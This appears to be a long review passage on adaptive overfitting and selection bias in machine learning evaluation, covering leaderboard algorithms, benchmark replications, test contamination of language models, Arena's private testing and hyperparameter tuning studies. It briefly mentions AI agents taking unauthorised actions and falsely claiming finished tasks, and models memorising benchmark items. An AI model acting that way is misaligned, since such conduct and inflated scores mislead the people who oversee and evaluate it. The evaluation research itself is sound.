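Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The organiser picks a step size, say 1 point. The algorithm scores each new model on the test set. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step, and it becomes the score to beat. Otherwise the algorithm shows the old best score again, so the team can't tell how far short its model fell.

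This limits how much information leaks because improvements are rare. With a step of 5 points, a team's best score can rise about 20 times at most, even if the team submits 10,000 models. Every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. Among 100 coin-tossing guessers in random order, only about five on average score higher than everyone before them, and fewer do so by a clear margin. The attacker therefore has a handful of useful guessers to combine instead of 100.

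Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a fixed list. This doesn't contradict the n² limit, because the Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best model so far. Because of the cube root, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly as the test set grows than it would with a square root. No leaderboard can get its worst error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

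A good step size is hard to choose beforehand, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. This version compares the new model with the old best item by item and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference. They ran the attack on it and on Kaggle's competition leaderboard, which reported scores to five decimal places. With 4,000 test labels, the Kaggle score soon moved far from the true value as submissions accumulated. The Ladder score deviated no more than they would expect from picking the best of the same number of random guessers. On real submissions from one competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking, so using the Ladder would have changed little for honest entrants.

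The protection weakens if one team has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a group of research agents if each kept its own best score and they shared their findings. Keeping a single running best for the whole group avoids the problem. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents an algorithm with a smaller error bound than the original Ladder. It also presents a new attack that works better on the earlier leaderboard algorithms than on the new one.

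The keep-or-undo rule in Karpathy's autoresearch resembles a Ladder with a step size of zero, but it protects much less against overfitting to the test set, because the agent receives the exact loss of every failed attempt.

### Counting the possible results

The Ladder's guarantee comes from counting how many different candidates the search could have produced. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the general rule, which they credit to Dwork and colleagues. Suppose each possible final model corresponds to one of M descriptions, and that someone fixed the list of descriptions before drawing the test items. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every one of those models has a test score within

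√( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy.

For a single model chosen in advance, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. The chance that at least one of M models has such an error is at most M times as large. Setting 2M × e^(−2ε²n) equal to d and solving for ε gives the formula. M counts every model the search could have produced, so the formula holds however the researcher found the model and however many others they tried.

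Bertran and colleagues apply this to a one-bit version of the Ladder, in which the searcher learns only whether each candidate beat the best so far. Suppose the test set has 5,000 items, and the searcher is allowed 50 submissions but stops after the seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the path to the seventh depends only on which six of the other 49 submissions were improvements, and there are about 14 million ways to choose them. With 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the margin of error is 2.4 points at the first and 4.7 at the seventh. The margin only doubles because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of possible paths.

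The same formula shows what different kinds of feedback cost. These are the 95% margins for 50 candidates on 5,000 items:

| What the searcher learns along the way | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the list is fixed | 2.8 |
| One bit per candidate, at most seven improvements | up to 4.7 |
| One bit per candidate, any number of improvements | 6.1 |
| The exact score of each candidate | 20.5 |

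The last figure is the counting argument's upper bound on overfitting, not a forecast that a search with exact scores will overfit by 20 points. The margins also widen quickly as the test set shrinks. With 500 items, the one-bit version's margins would run from 7.5 to about 15 points, more than many of the gains a researcher would want to confirm.

Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning in a method called SparseValidate. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout set but limits how many answers can be failures. If at most five of 400 answers are failures, the sequence of answers can be encoded in about 36 bits instead of 400. Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate also works for questions that aren't about averages, such as whether an analysis selects roughly the same variables on the training and holdout sets.

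### Why ordinary research may stay far from the worst case

Researchers have reused benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for years with much less damage than √(k/n) would allow. Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations apply together. Blum and Hardt suggest one of the simplest, that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder.

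Mania and colleagues' own explanation is that models resemble each other. They took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often two of them were both right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the accuracy of these models, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the expected luck of the best model in a fixed list by a little over a third. Twenty models chosen at random from an automated search over network designs also agreed often, on 97.5% of images. These models were so accurate that independent mistakes would have given about 94%, so the correlation is again about 0.6.

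On 50,000 images, a standard calculation allows 257,397 models from a fixed list before the risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity between the models raises that number only about fourfold. To reach 100 million, Mania and colleagues have to assume that the images divide into easy ones that every model gets right and hard ones on which models err independently. Even 100 million isn't many for an adaptive search. If the choice of the third model can depend on the exact scores of the first two, there are up to about 2.5 billion possible third models. Similarity is therefore a good reason to expect less selection bias, but it doesn't by itself explain why adaptive overfitting is mild.

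Inflating a test score through repeated queries is harder when each question has more possible answers. When there are only two, reversing a wrong answer makes it right, but an attacker who knows that an ImageNet answer is wrong still has 999 other categories to choose from. Feldman and colleagues prove that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least about m/2 times as many queries with m categories as with two to reach the same inflation. An attacker with a good model can narrow the options. The best ImageNet attack in their paper considered only the two categories that an existing model ranked highest for each image, and inflated accuracy by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. With the same ratio of queries to items, the vote among 100 guessers on 1,000 questions gained 10 points. Alignment tests that ask for a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a transcript shows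 deception, lack the protection that extra categories provide.

The worst case requires an analyst who uses every past score perfectly, but real people forget. Zrnic and Hardt model the analyst as having a state of knowledge that each new result updates. In one version, the influence of old results shrinks by a factor λ each round, like a bias towards recent events. The error then grows with the square root of the product of two terms, the logarithm of the number of rounds and a penalty for long memory. The penalty is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when it is 0.9 and about 460 when it is 0.99. In another version, early results count most and new ones matter less and less, which also limits overfitting.

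Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object to the idea that researchers' short memories limit overfitting, because it seems untestable and gives no advice on how to avoid or detect overfitting. Even if forgetting has protected human research, it may not protect automated searches, because an agent that logs all its runs and rereads the log before each proposal forgets much less than a person does.

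Arora and Zhang's own explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. A trained network has millions of parameters, but another researcher can reproduce its performance from a page of instructions. They measure the length of those instructions by imagining a referee who must reproduce the result and knows everything about the field up to the day the test set was created, but nothing later. The instructions can simply say "train with momentum 0.9", because that technique is older than ImageNet. But they have to explain batch normalization in full, because it came later and may have caught on because it raised benchmark scores.

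For ResNet-152, a well-known image model, Arora and Zhang arrive at a description length of between 426 and 1,032 bits. The range depends on how they count English text and on whether the referee already knows AlexNet, an influential earlier model. ResNet-152 got 4.49% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images wrong, meaning that the right label wasn't among its top five guesses. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 7.4% to 9.5%, depending on which description length is used. The bound is loose, but it holds however many models people tried on the way to this one. Research agents have since made the idea easier to test, and Bertran and colleagues have done so by passing short descriptions from one agent to another.

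The length of an alignment method's description depends on what the referee needs to reproduce the result. "Fine-tune on dialogues in which the assistant stands by correct answers, at half the usual learning rate" is short. But if the researcher wrote a thousand dialogues one by one in response to failures on the evaluation set, the description has to include them all. A recipe that generates its data from a brief prompt has a shorter description than one with a hand-tuned dataset, so it has a lower risk of overfitting the evaluation set, even if both get the same score.

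### What the theorems assume

All these guarantees count or limit the information that passes from the test set to the researcher, so they fail if information gets out some other way. In the sycophancy example, the researcher read the failed dialogues after each round. Fifty dialogues reveal much more about the set than fifty scores, and the margins for adaptive searches don't account for this. A language model may also have seen the test items in its training data. A short prompt may then be enough to bring back memorized items, even if the prompt itself contains little information about them. Bertran and colleagues argue that memorization doesn't explain their results, partly because their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but they regard only freshly collected data as a direct answer.

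The formulas also treat the items as independent draws. Alignment researchers often generate items from templates or with a language model, which can produce near-copies. If 500 items come from 50 templates, and a model gets either all or none of each template's items right, the set gives only about as much information as 50 independent items. The standard error at 80% accuracy is then 5.7 points instead of 1.8, and every margin also grows about threefold.

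Most importantly, new data must come from the same distribution as the old. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) sets out the current framework, in which the dataset is a sample from a distribution and an answer counts as accurate if it is close to the average over that distribution. The margins therefore don't cover distribution shift.

The theorems also don't establish whether the score measures the right thing. By this theory's definitions, the model that never changes its answers hasn't overfitted.

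## Evidence from new test sets, competitions and public leaderboards

Researchers can estimate how far a field has overfitted to a well-known test set by building a second one with the same procedure and scoring existing models on both. If years of tuning have fitted the models to the old items, they should do worse on the new ones. But the new items may be slightly harder, which would also lower scores, so researchers also compare the models' rankings on the two sets and check whether the models that gained most on the old set kept their gains on the new one.

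### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-10's makers had taken its images from a much larger collection sorted by keyword, and had left many suitable ones unused. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and gathered new images in the same proportions. The proportions matter because the mix of images within a class can be unusual. The most common keyword among the aeroplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked candidates by following the original instructions to annotators, and a second reviewed them. The team removed near-duplicates and ran no model on the images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

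Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first tested 30 models on new CIFAR-10 images. All of them did worse than on the original test set, and the deep learning models typically lost 4 to 10 percentage points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they added more models and a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress. The rankings hardly changed, though. The best model on the original ImageNet test set fell from 83% to 72% and ranked third on the new one.

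Sampling noise is too small to explain such drops, since it amounts to about one point either way on 10,000 images. The remaining explanations are adaptive overfitting and distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, a model's new score was roughly 1.69 times its old score minus 72.7. A model with 93% on the old images would therefore get about 84.5% on the new ones, and a model with 97% would get about 91.2%, so a four-point lead on the old images would grow to almost seven points on the new ones. The later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if they had gained mainly by overfitting to those images, much of their lead should have disappeared on the new ones.

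Harder images would produce the observed pattern. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. If the difficulties follow a bell curve and every image becomes harder by the same amount, every classifier moves down the curve by the same distance. Strong classifiers lose fewer points because fewer images lie near the limit of their ability. The last column below applies one shift, 0.45 standard deviations, to all the old scores:

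| CIFAR-10 classifier | Old images | New images | Predicted by one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (no deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Early deep network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Best model in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

A single fitted number reproduces all five new scores to within half a point, and the remaining differences do not grow with the amount of tuning. Recht and colleagues warn that their model is only an illustration. They also acknowledge that if reusing a test set made every model lose about the same number of points, their comparison would not reveal the loss, because the rankings and later gains would remain.

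The ImageNet study also showed how easily the procedure for building a test set can go wrong. Recht and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether each candidate image matched its label, then built three versions of the new test set that differed in how often workers had to agree that an image matched. All three used correctly labelled images from the same pool. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on one version, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third.

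The version with the 11.8-point drop was meant to match ImageNet in how often workers accepted the images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it probably didn't. The matching relied on about ten workers per image, and the candidate pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did. A candidate that eight of ten workers accepted was therefore more likely to be a doubtful image that they had accepted by chance. This is selection bias again, but in the choice of test items rather than models. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers accepted 85.2% of the old images and 80.7% of the new ones on average. After correcting for the bias, only 3.6 points of the drop, plus or minus 1.5, remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for all, some or none of that remainder.

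### Competitions with a random split

Splitting one test set at random avoids the problem of matching a new test set to an old one. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, and their score on the private part determines the final ranking. If the split is random, distribution shift can't explain a gap between the two scores.

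Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was under two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were about one point at most. A speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, but its top submissions did slightly better on the private items.

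Some overfitting probably did occur, but it was seldom large enough to matter. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap a random split would produce by chance, and found more large gaps than expected in most of the contests they examined closely. The excess was greatest among top submissions and smallest among teams' first submissions, as would happen if teams were adapting to the public items. One weakness of the test is that it treats similar submissions as if each had its own random split. Also, with hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

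Five competitions had larger gaps. One did not split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A third had a public set of 90 items, and the last two had private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because small sets make the public and private scores noisy and partly because the gap narrowed among the best submissions in these contests. This is reasonable for judging ordinary competitions, but it excludes some of the cases most relevant to alignment research. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

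*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) also interprets the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops mainly as distribution shift, and notes that the larger-scale evidence suggests the same explanation.

### Language models and leaked questions

Developers train language models on text from the web, which may include test questions and their answers. This contamination can let a model answer old questions from memory, even if nobody used those questions to choose between models. A team can also choose models by their benchmark score without any test question entering the training data. Both contamination and this kind of selection lead to lower scores on new questions than on old ones.

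Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran a close equivalent of the CIFAR-10 study in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular arithmetic benchmark, without help from any language model. The new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also checked that it was no harder. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved about four problems from either set. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8k also scored about the same on both.

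The worst models lost 8 points on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 lost almost nothing. For a single model, a gap of two or three points means little, because a score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of 1.2 points. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to lose more, which suggests that some had memorised part of it. But the relation was loose, and one of the most overfitted models gave that text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data contain a few GSM8k problems, showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose which saved version of a model to release by its GSM8k score. Only choosing by score reuses the test set, and the study can't show how much of the 8 points it caused.

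The evidence of contamination is clearer for more recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" to mean test items entering the training data, and "benchmaxxing" to mean optimising towards a benchmark without its test items. (*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between contamination and "biased overtraining".) To detect leaks, the 2026 study let four base models, which have not been trained as assistants, keep writing after answering a test question. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the official solutions and in one case a spelling mistake.

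Marking every reproduced item as wrong lowered that model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. The correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On HumanEval it lowered the score from 100 to under 4, surely below the model's real ability. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to rely too heavily on the stable rankings of the image benchmarks, because leaked items can help one model far more than another even without repeated testing.

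Benchmaxxing is harder to isolate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reran a comparison on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had changed slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could be due to tuning towards the old tasks, memory of them, or changes that made the tasks harder. A model's output can reveal more than its score. On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, while its predecessor did so on one.

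Studies of safety benchmarks have found gaps too, though their new items differ more from the old. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) rewrote the harmful requests in a 2024 benchmark and tested 14 models on both versions, scoring 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. On the English prompts the average score fell by 0.06, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.20 and Kimi K2 lost 0.19, which took Kimi K2 from fourth place to ninth. With 670 new English prompts, losses that large are unlikely to be noise. Some developers may have fitted their safety training to the older style of request. But the new prompts were written by a different method, which is meant to produce more realistic requests and opens half of them with an appeal to authority. That distribution shift could cause the same losses if it happened to affect some models more than others.

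*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports even larger gaps for models that filter harmful prompts. One filter's accuracy was 57.2 points lower on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The new prompts are again of a different kind, because they hide the harmful request in a professional context. To tell overfitting from distribution shift, researchers would need a safety equivalent of GSM1k, with new prompts written by the same procedure as the public ones and a check that they are equally hard.

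### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores that work like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Users keep supplying new prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. A company can still enter several versions of a model and publish the one with the best score.

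*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's vision leaderboard. Google tested ten over three months. Singh and colleagues also entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

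Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. With that error, the best of 27 equally good variants would on average score about 20 points too high.

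The main dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, and their text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena answered that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Some of the simulated gain is also genuine, because picking a better variant isn't luck. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points. Luck alone therefore seems to be worth 10 or 20 points, enough to overtake several close rivals but far short of 100. (Neither side is disinterested, since many of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which has models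 on the leaderboard.)

Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. New votes do remove the part due to luck, just as fresh questions do for a winning recipe. They don't remove the advantage of a variant that suits Arena's voters but is no better elsewhere. Willison (2025) quotes an Arena statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Singh and colleagues tested the related worry that companies could train on the prompts they receive through Arena. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

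Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three. Arena instead adopted a policy in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, under which a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, another point on which Singh and colleagues had criticised it. Companies may still test several variants and see the results in private, and a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this. The preliminary label addresses scores that are high by luck, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried.

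According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced an Alignment Index in October 2026. The index uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. If developers start choosing between variants by this index, its scores will be open to the same bias.

### Smaller test sets and faster searches

The image benchmarks and Kaggle contests are good evidence that adaptive overfitting did little damage in communities of human researchers with thousands of test items. Alignment researchers often have far fewer. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, with 440 prompts, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written harmful content, with up to 274,000 samples. The table shows what these sizes would mean for a researcher who tries 400 equally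 good recipes, each with a true score of 80% and independent errors:

| Test set | Items | Standard error in points | Average luck of the best of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts for safety filters | 145 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| *AIR-BENCH Live*, all languages | 2,680 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| New ImageNet test set | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| ToxiGen | 274,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

These figures would be lower if the recipes were similar, and higher if the researcher adapted to earlier scores or if the items included near-copies (a particular risk for a large machine-written set). They also apply only if the researcher uses the whole set. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, so for someone working on one kind of refusal, a single changed answer moves the score by ten points.

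The largest Kaggle contest in the study drew 35,247 submissions, far more than a typical automated search on an alignment problem makes, so the number of attempts is less new than it may seem. But those submissions came from many separate teams, and each team learned mostly from its own scores. A research agent that makes 400 runs can read all the earlier results before it proposes the next run. No study of past competitions can show how much difference this makes, because there is no comparable data from Kaggle teams that pooled their logs, or from a version of ImageNet with 500 images and a hundred times as many experiments.

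The comparison that found little sign of overfitting to ImageNet's test set would also be hard to repeat for a new alignment benchmark. It relied on models from a decade of research, which let Recht and colleagues check whether later models lost more of their gains on new data. An agent that finishes its search in a week leaves no such history, unless it saves its early candidates and someone scores them on new items too. To answer the question directly, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they set the number of attempts and the size of the test set, then measure how much the winner's score drops on new data.

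## Controlled experiments on hyperparameter tuning

Hyperparameter tuning suits controlled experiments because the experimenter can decide how many configurations to try, record every score and hold out data that play no part in the choice. Small models train fast enough to repeat the whole search dozens of times, so the experimenter can measure the average inflation in the selected configuration's score instead of judging from one search that may have been unusually lucky.

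### Random search and its budget

Researchers used to pick hyperparameters by hand or with a grid, which tries every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued for drawing each configuration at random. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine. They tuned seven hyperparameters of a neural network on eight image datasets and found that only one to four mattered much, and which ones varied by dataset. Random searches of eight trials did as well as or better than grids that averaged 100 trials.

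Running more trials raises the chance of finding a good configuration in the same way that it raises the chance of finding a rare shortcut. If good configurations fill 1% of the search space, T random trials include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^T.

Random trials are independent, so one search of 256 trials can also serve as 32 separate searches of eight. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) uses this independence to estimate the expected best validation score for each possible budget. The paper reports the whole curve because the better method can depend on the budget.

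Suppose that method A is forgiving. It scores 70% with half of its configurations and 72% with the other half. Method B is fussy, scoring 76% with one configuration in ten and 66% with the rest. (The numbers are invented, and the scores contain no noise.) The expected best scores are:

| Runs per method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
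| 20 | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 72.0% | 76.0% |

A team with $500 for each method can afford five runs at $100 each and will probably prefer method A. If runs cost $5 each, it can afford 100 and will almost certainly prefer method B. Cheaper runs can therefore reverse a conclusion even without overfitting.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network was ahead after that. The best of 50 trials scored 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. But a network run took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, and a logistic regression run took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten network runs took as long as about 250 logistic regression runs, so which model does better also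 depends on whether the budget counts trials or time.

The natural way to estimate the curve at a budget of two trials is to average the best scores from every possible pair of trials. With scores of 60, 70 and 80, the pairs have best scores of 70, 80 and 80, which average 76.7. The formula that Dodge and colleagues used also allows a trial to be paired with itself, which gives 74.4. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this makes the estimate too low on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 trials per search, the error made the worse of two networks look better at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

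Even a correct curve shows only validation scores. These rise with a longer search both because it finds better configurations and because more trials give more chances of a lucky score. Separating the two effects requires data not used in the search and an estimate of how much scores vary by chance.

### How much results vary between runs

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of randomness change results on five tasks, using about eight years of GPU time. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the parameters' starting values generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples.

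They then held all of these fixed and repeated only the tuning, with 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials each. On average, the results varied about as much as they did with different starting values. Two teams can therefore tune the same method in the same way, on the same data, and get noticeably different scores. Repeating only the final training with several seeds, as many papers do, doesn't capture this variation.

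On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling the data closely matched the usual standard error for a test set of that size, so most of this variation seems to come from having too few test items. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that, on two kinds of benchmark, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

Ideally, a team would repeat the whole procedure many times, including tuning, with new data splits each time. Bouthillier and colleagues thought this required too much computing for most researchers. They suggest tuning once and then varying as many other sources of randomness as possible. This comes closer to the ideal estimate than varying only some of them, and it needs 51 times less computing than the full procedure. Cheap runs make the full procedure realistic for small models.

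### Choosing on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues carried out the full procedure to find out how much a researcher gains by tuning on the test set. They used five benchmarks and eight models for each. MNIST-1D consists of short signals based on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. The other three are language tasks: RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each model, they repeated these steps 30 times:

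1. Draw a new random split into training, validation and test data, with validation and test sets of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each including a seed for the starting values.
3. Train one model per configuration and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.
5. Subtract the first one's test score from the second one's.

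The experiment used 36,000 trained models and about 8,000 GPU-hours. Both choices come from the same 30 trained models, so the gap in step 5 depends only on which set the researcher used to choose. The two sets also estimate true accuracy equally well, because they are the same size and were drawn in the same way. The configuration chosen on the test set should therefore be no better on average than the one chosen on the other set, and the average gap should be due entirely to luck.

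Fregonara and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 with the replication images that Recht and colleagues collected. On those images, the configurations chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%. Although Fregonara and colleagues call the gap adaptive overfitting, they measured selection bias, because random search never uses earlier scores to pick later candidates.

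The table averages their results over the eight models for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Test items | Gap in points | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48.3% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20.0% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 12.9% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 41.2% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 25.8% |

When there was no gap, the same configuration had nearly always scored best on both sets. This happened in almost half of the runs on the two image benchmarks, where the best configuration often stood out. It was rarer on the language tasks, where fine-tuning is noisy and the test sets are small.

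The gap was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but the paper's significance rule was easy to meet. A configuration chosen for its test score can't score lower than another on the same test set, so the gap is never negative. Under that rule, 4 positive gaps and 26 ties would have counted as significant.

The gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation for 35 of the 40 combinations, so Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the damage is mild. That is fair for someone who reports a single run, but averaging 30 runs on MRPC would reduce the random error to about 0.24 points without reducing the 1.3-point bias. The bias therefore matters more for teams that use cheap runs to report precise averages.

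Tuning all eight models on the test set barely changed their rankings, because every model gained a similar amount. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but in both cases the two models had been too close to distinguish.

The ranking would not hold if only some of the models were tuned on the test set. If only the lower-ranked model in each neighbouring pair of the MRPC ranking were tuned this way, then by the reported averages it would overtake its neighbour in five of the seven pairs. On CIFAR-10, which has a much larger test set, this would happen in only one of seven pairs. Fregonara and colleagues also warn against mixing the two kinds of score, and they ask researchers to disclose when they have tuned on test data.

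The study doesn't show how the gap grows with the number of configurations tried. In one check, Fregonara and colleagues raised that number from 30 to 100 for a single MNIST-1D model, and the share of runs with no gap fell from 57% to 53%. But they also enlarged the validation and test sets to 10,000 items each, which reduces the role of chance, so the check can't isolate the effect of trying more configurations.

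The evidence on the effect of test-set size is better. When Fregonara and colleagues chose configurations directly on the 2,000 replication images, the score on those images was about 0.4 points higher than when they chose in either of the other ways. That gap is roughly three times the one on the 11,040 ordinary test images, and the standard error is also about three times as large on the smaller set. Alignment benchmarks with a few hundred items are closer in size to RTE, where one model's gap reached 2.8 points.

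### When more tuning picks a worse model

In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, tuning on the test set made the reported score too high but left the chosen model about as good as before. Tuning can also make the chosen model worse, by replacing a good configuration with a worse one that happens to score better on the validation set. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this *overtuning* and define it as the true error of the current choice minus the lowest true error of any configuration that has had the best validation score at some point in the search so far.

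Suppose the default configuration has a true error of 30%. The search finds a configuration with a true error of 24%, but later replaces it with one at 27% that had a luckier validation score. The overtuning is 3 points, which is half of the 6-point improvement the search could have kept, so the relative overtuning is 0.5. A value above 1 means that tuning ended with a configuration worse than the default.

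Schneider and colleagues calculated this for searches from seven published studies that recorded both validation and test scores. They left out the 38.5% of searches in which no leading configuration improved the test score by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because the relative measure becomes unstable when the possible improvement is close to zero. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

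The 10% figure leaves out some searches, which may include further cases because in some of them nothing beat the default and any change could only do harm. The figure is also an average across studies that differed widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches were overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

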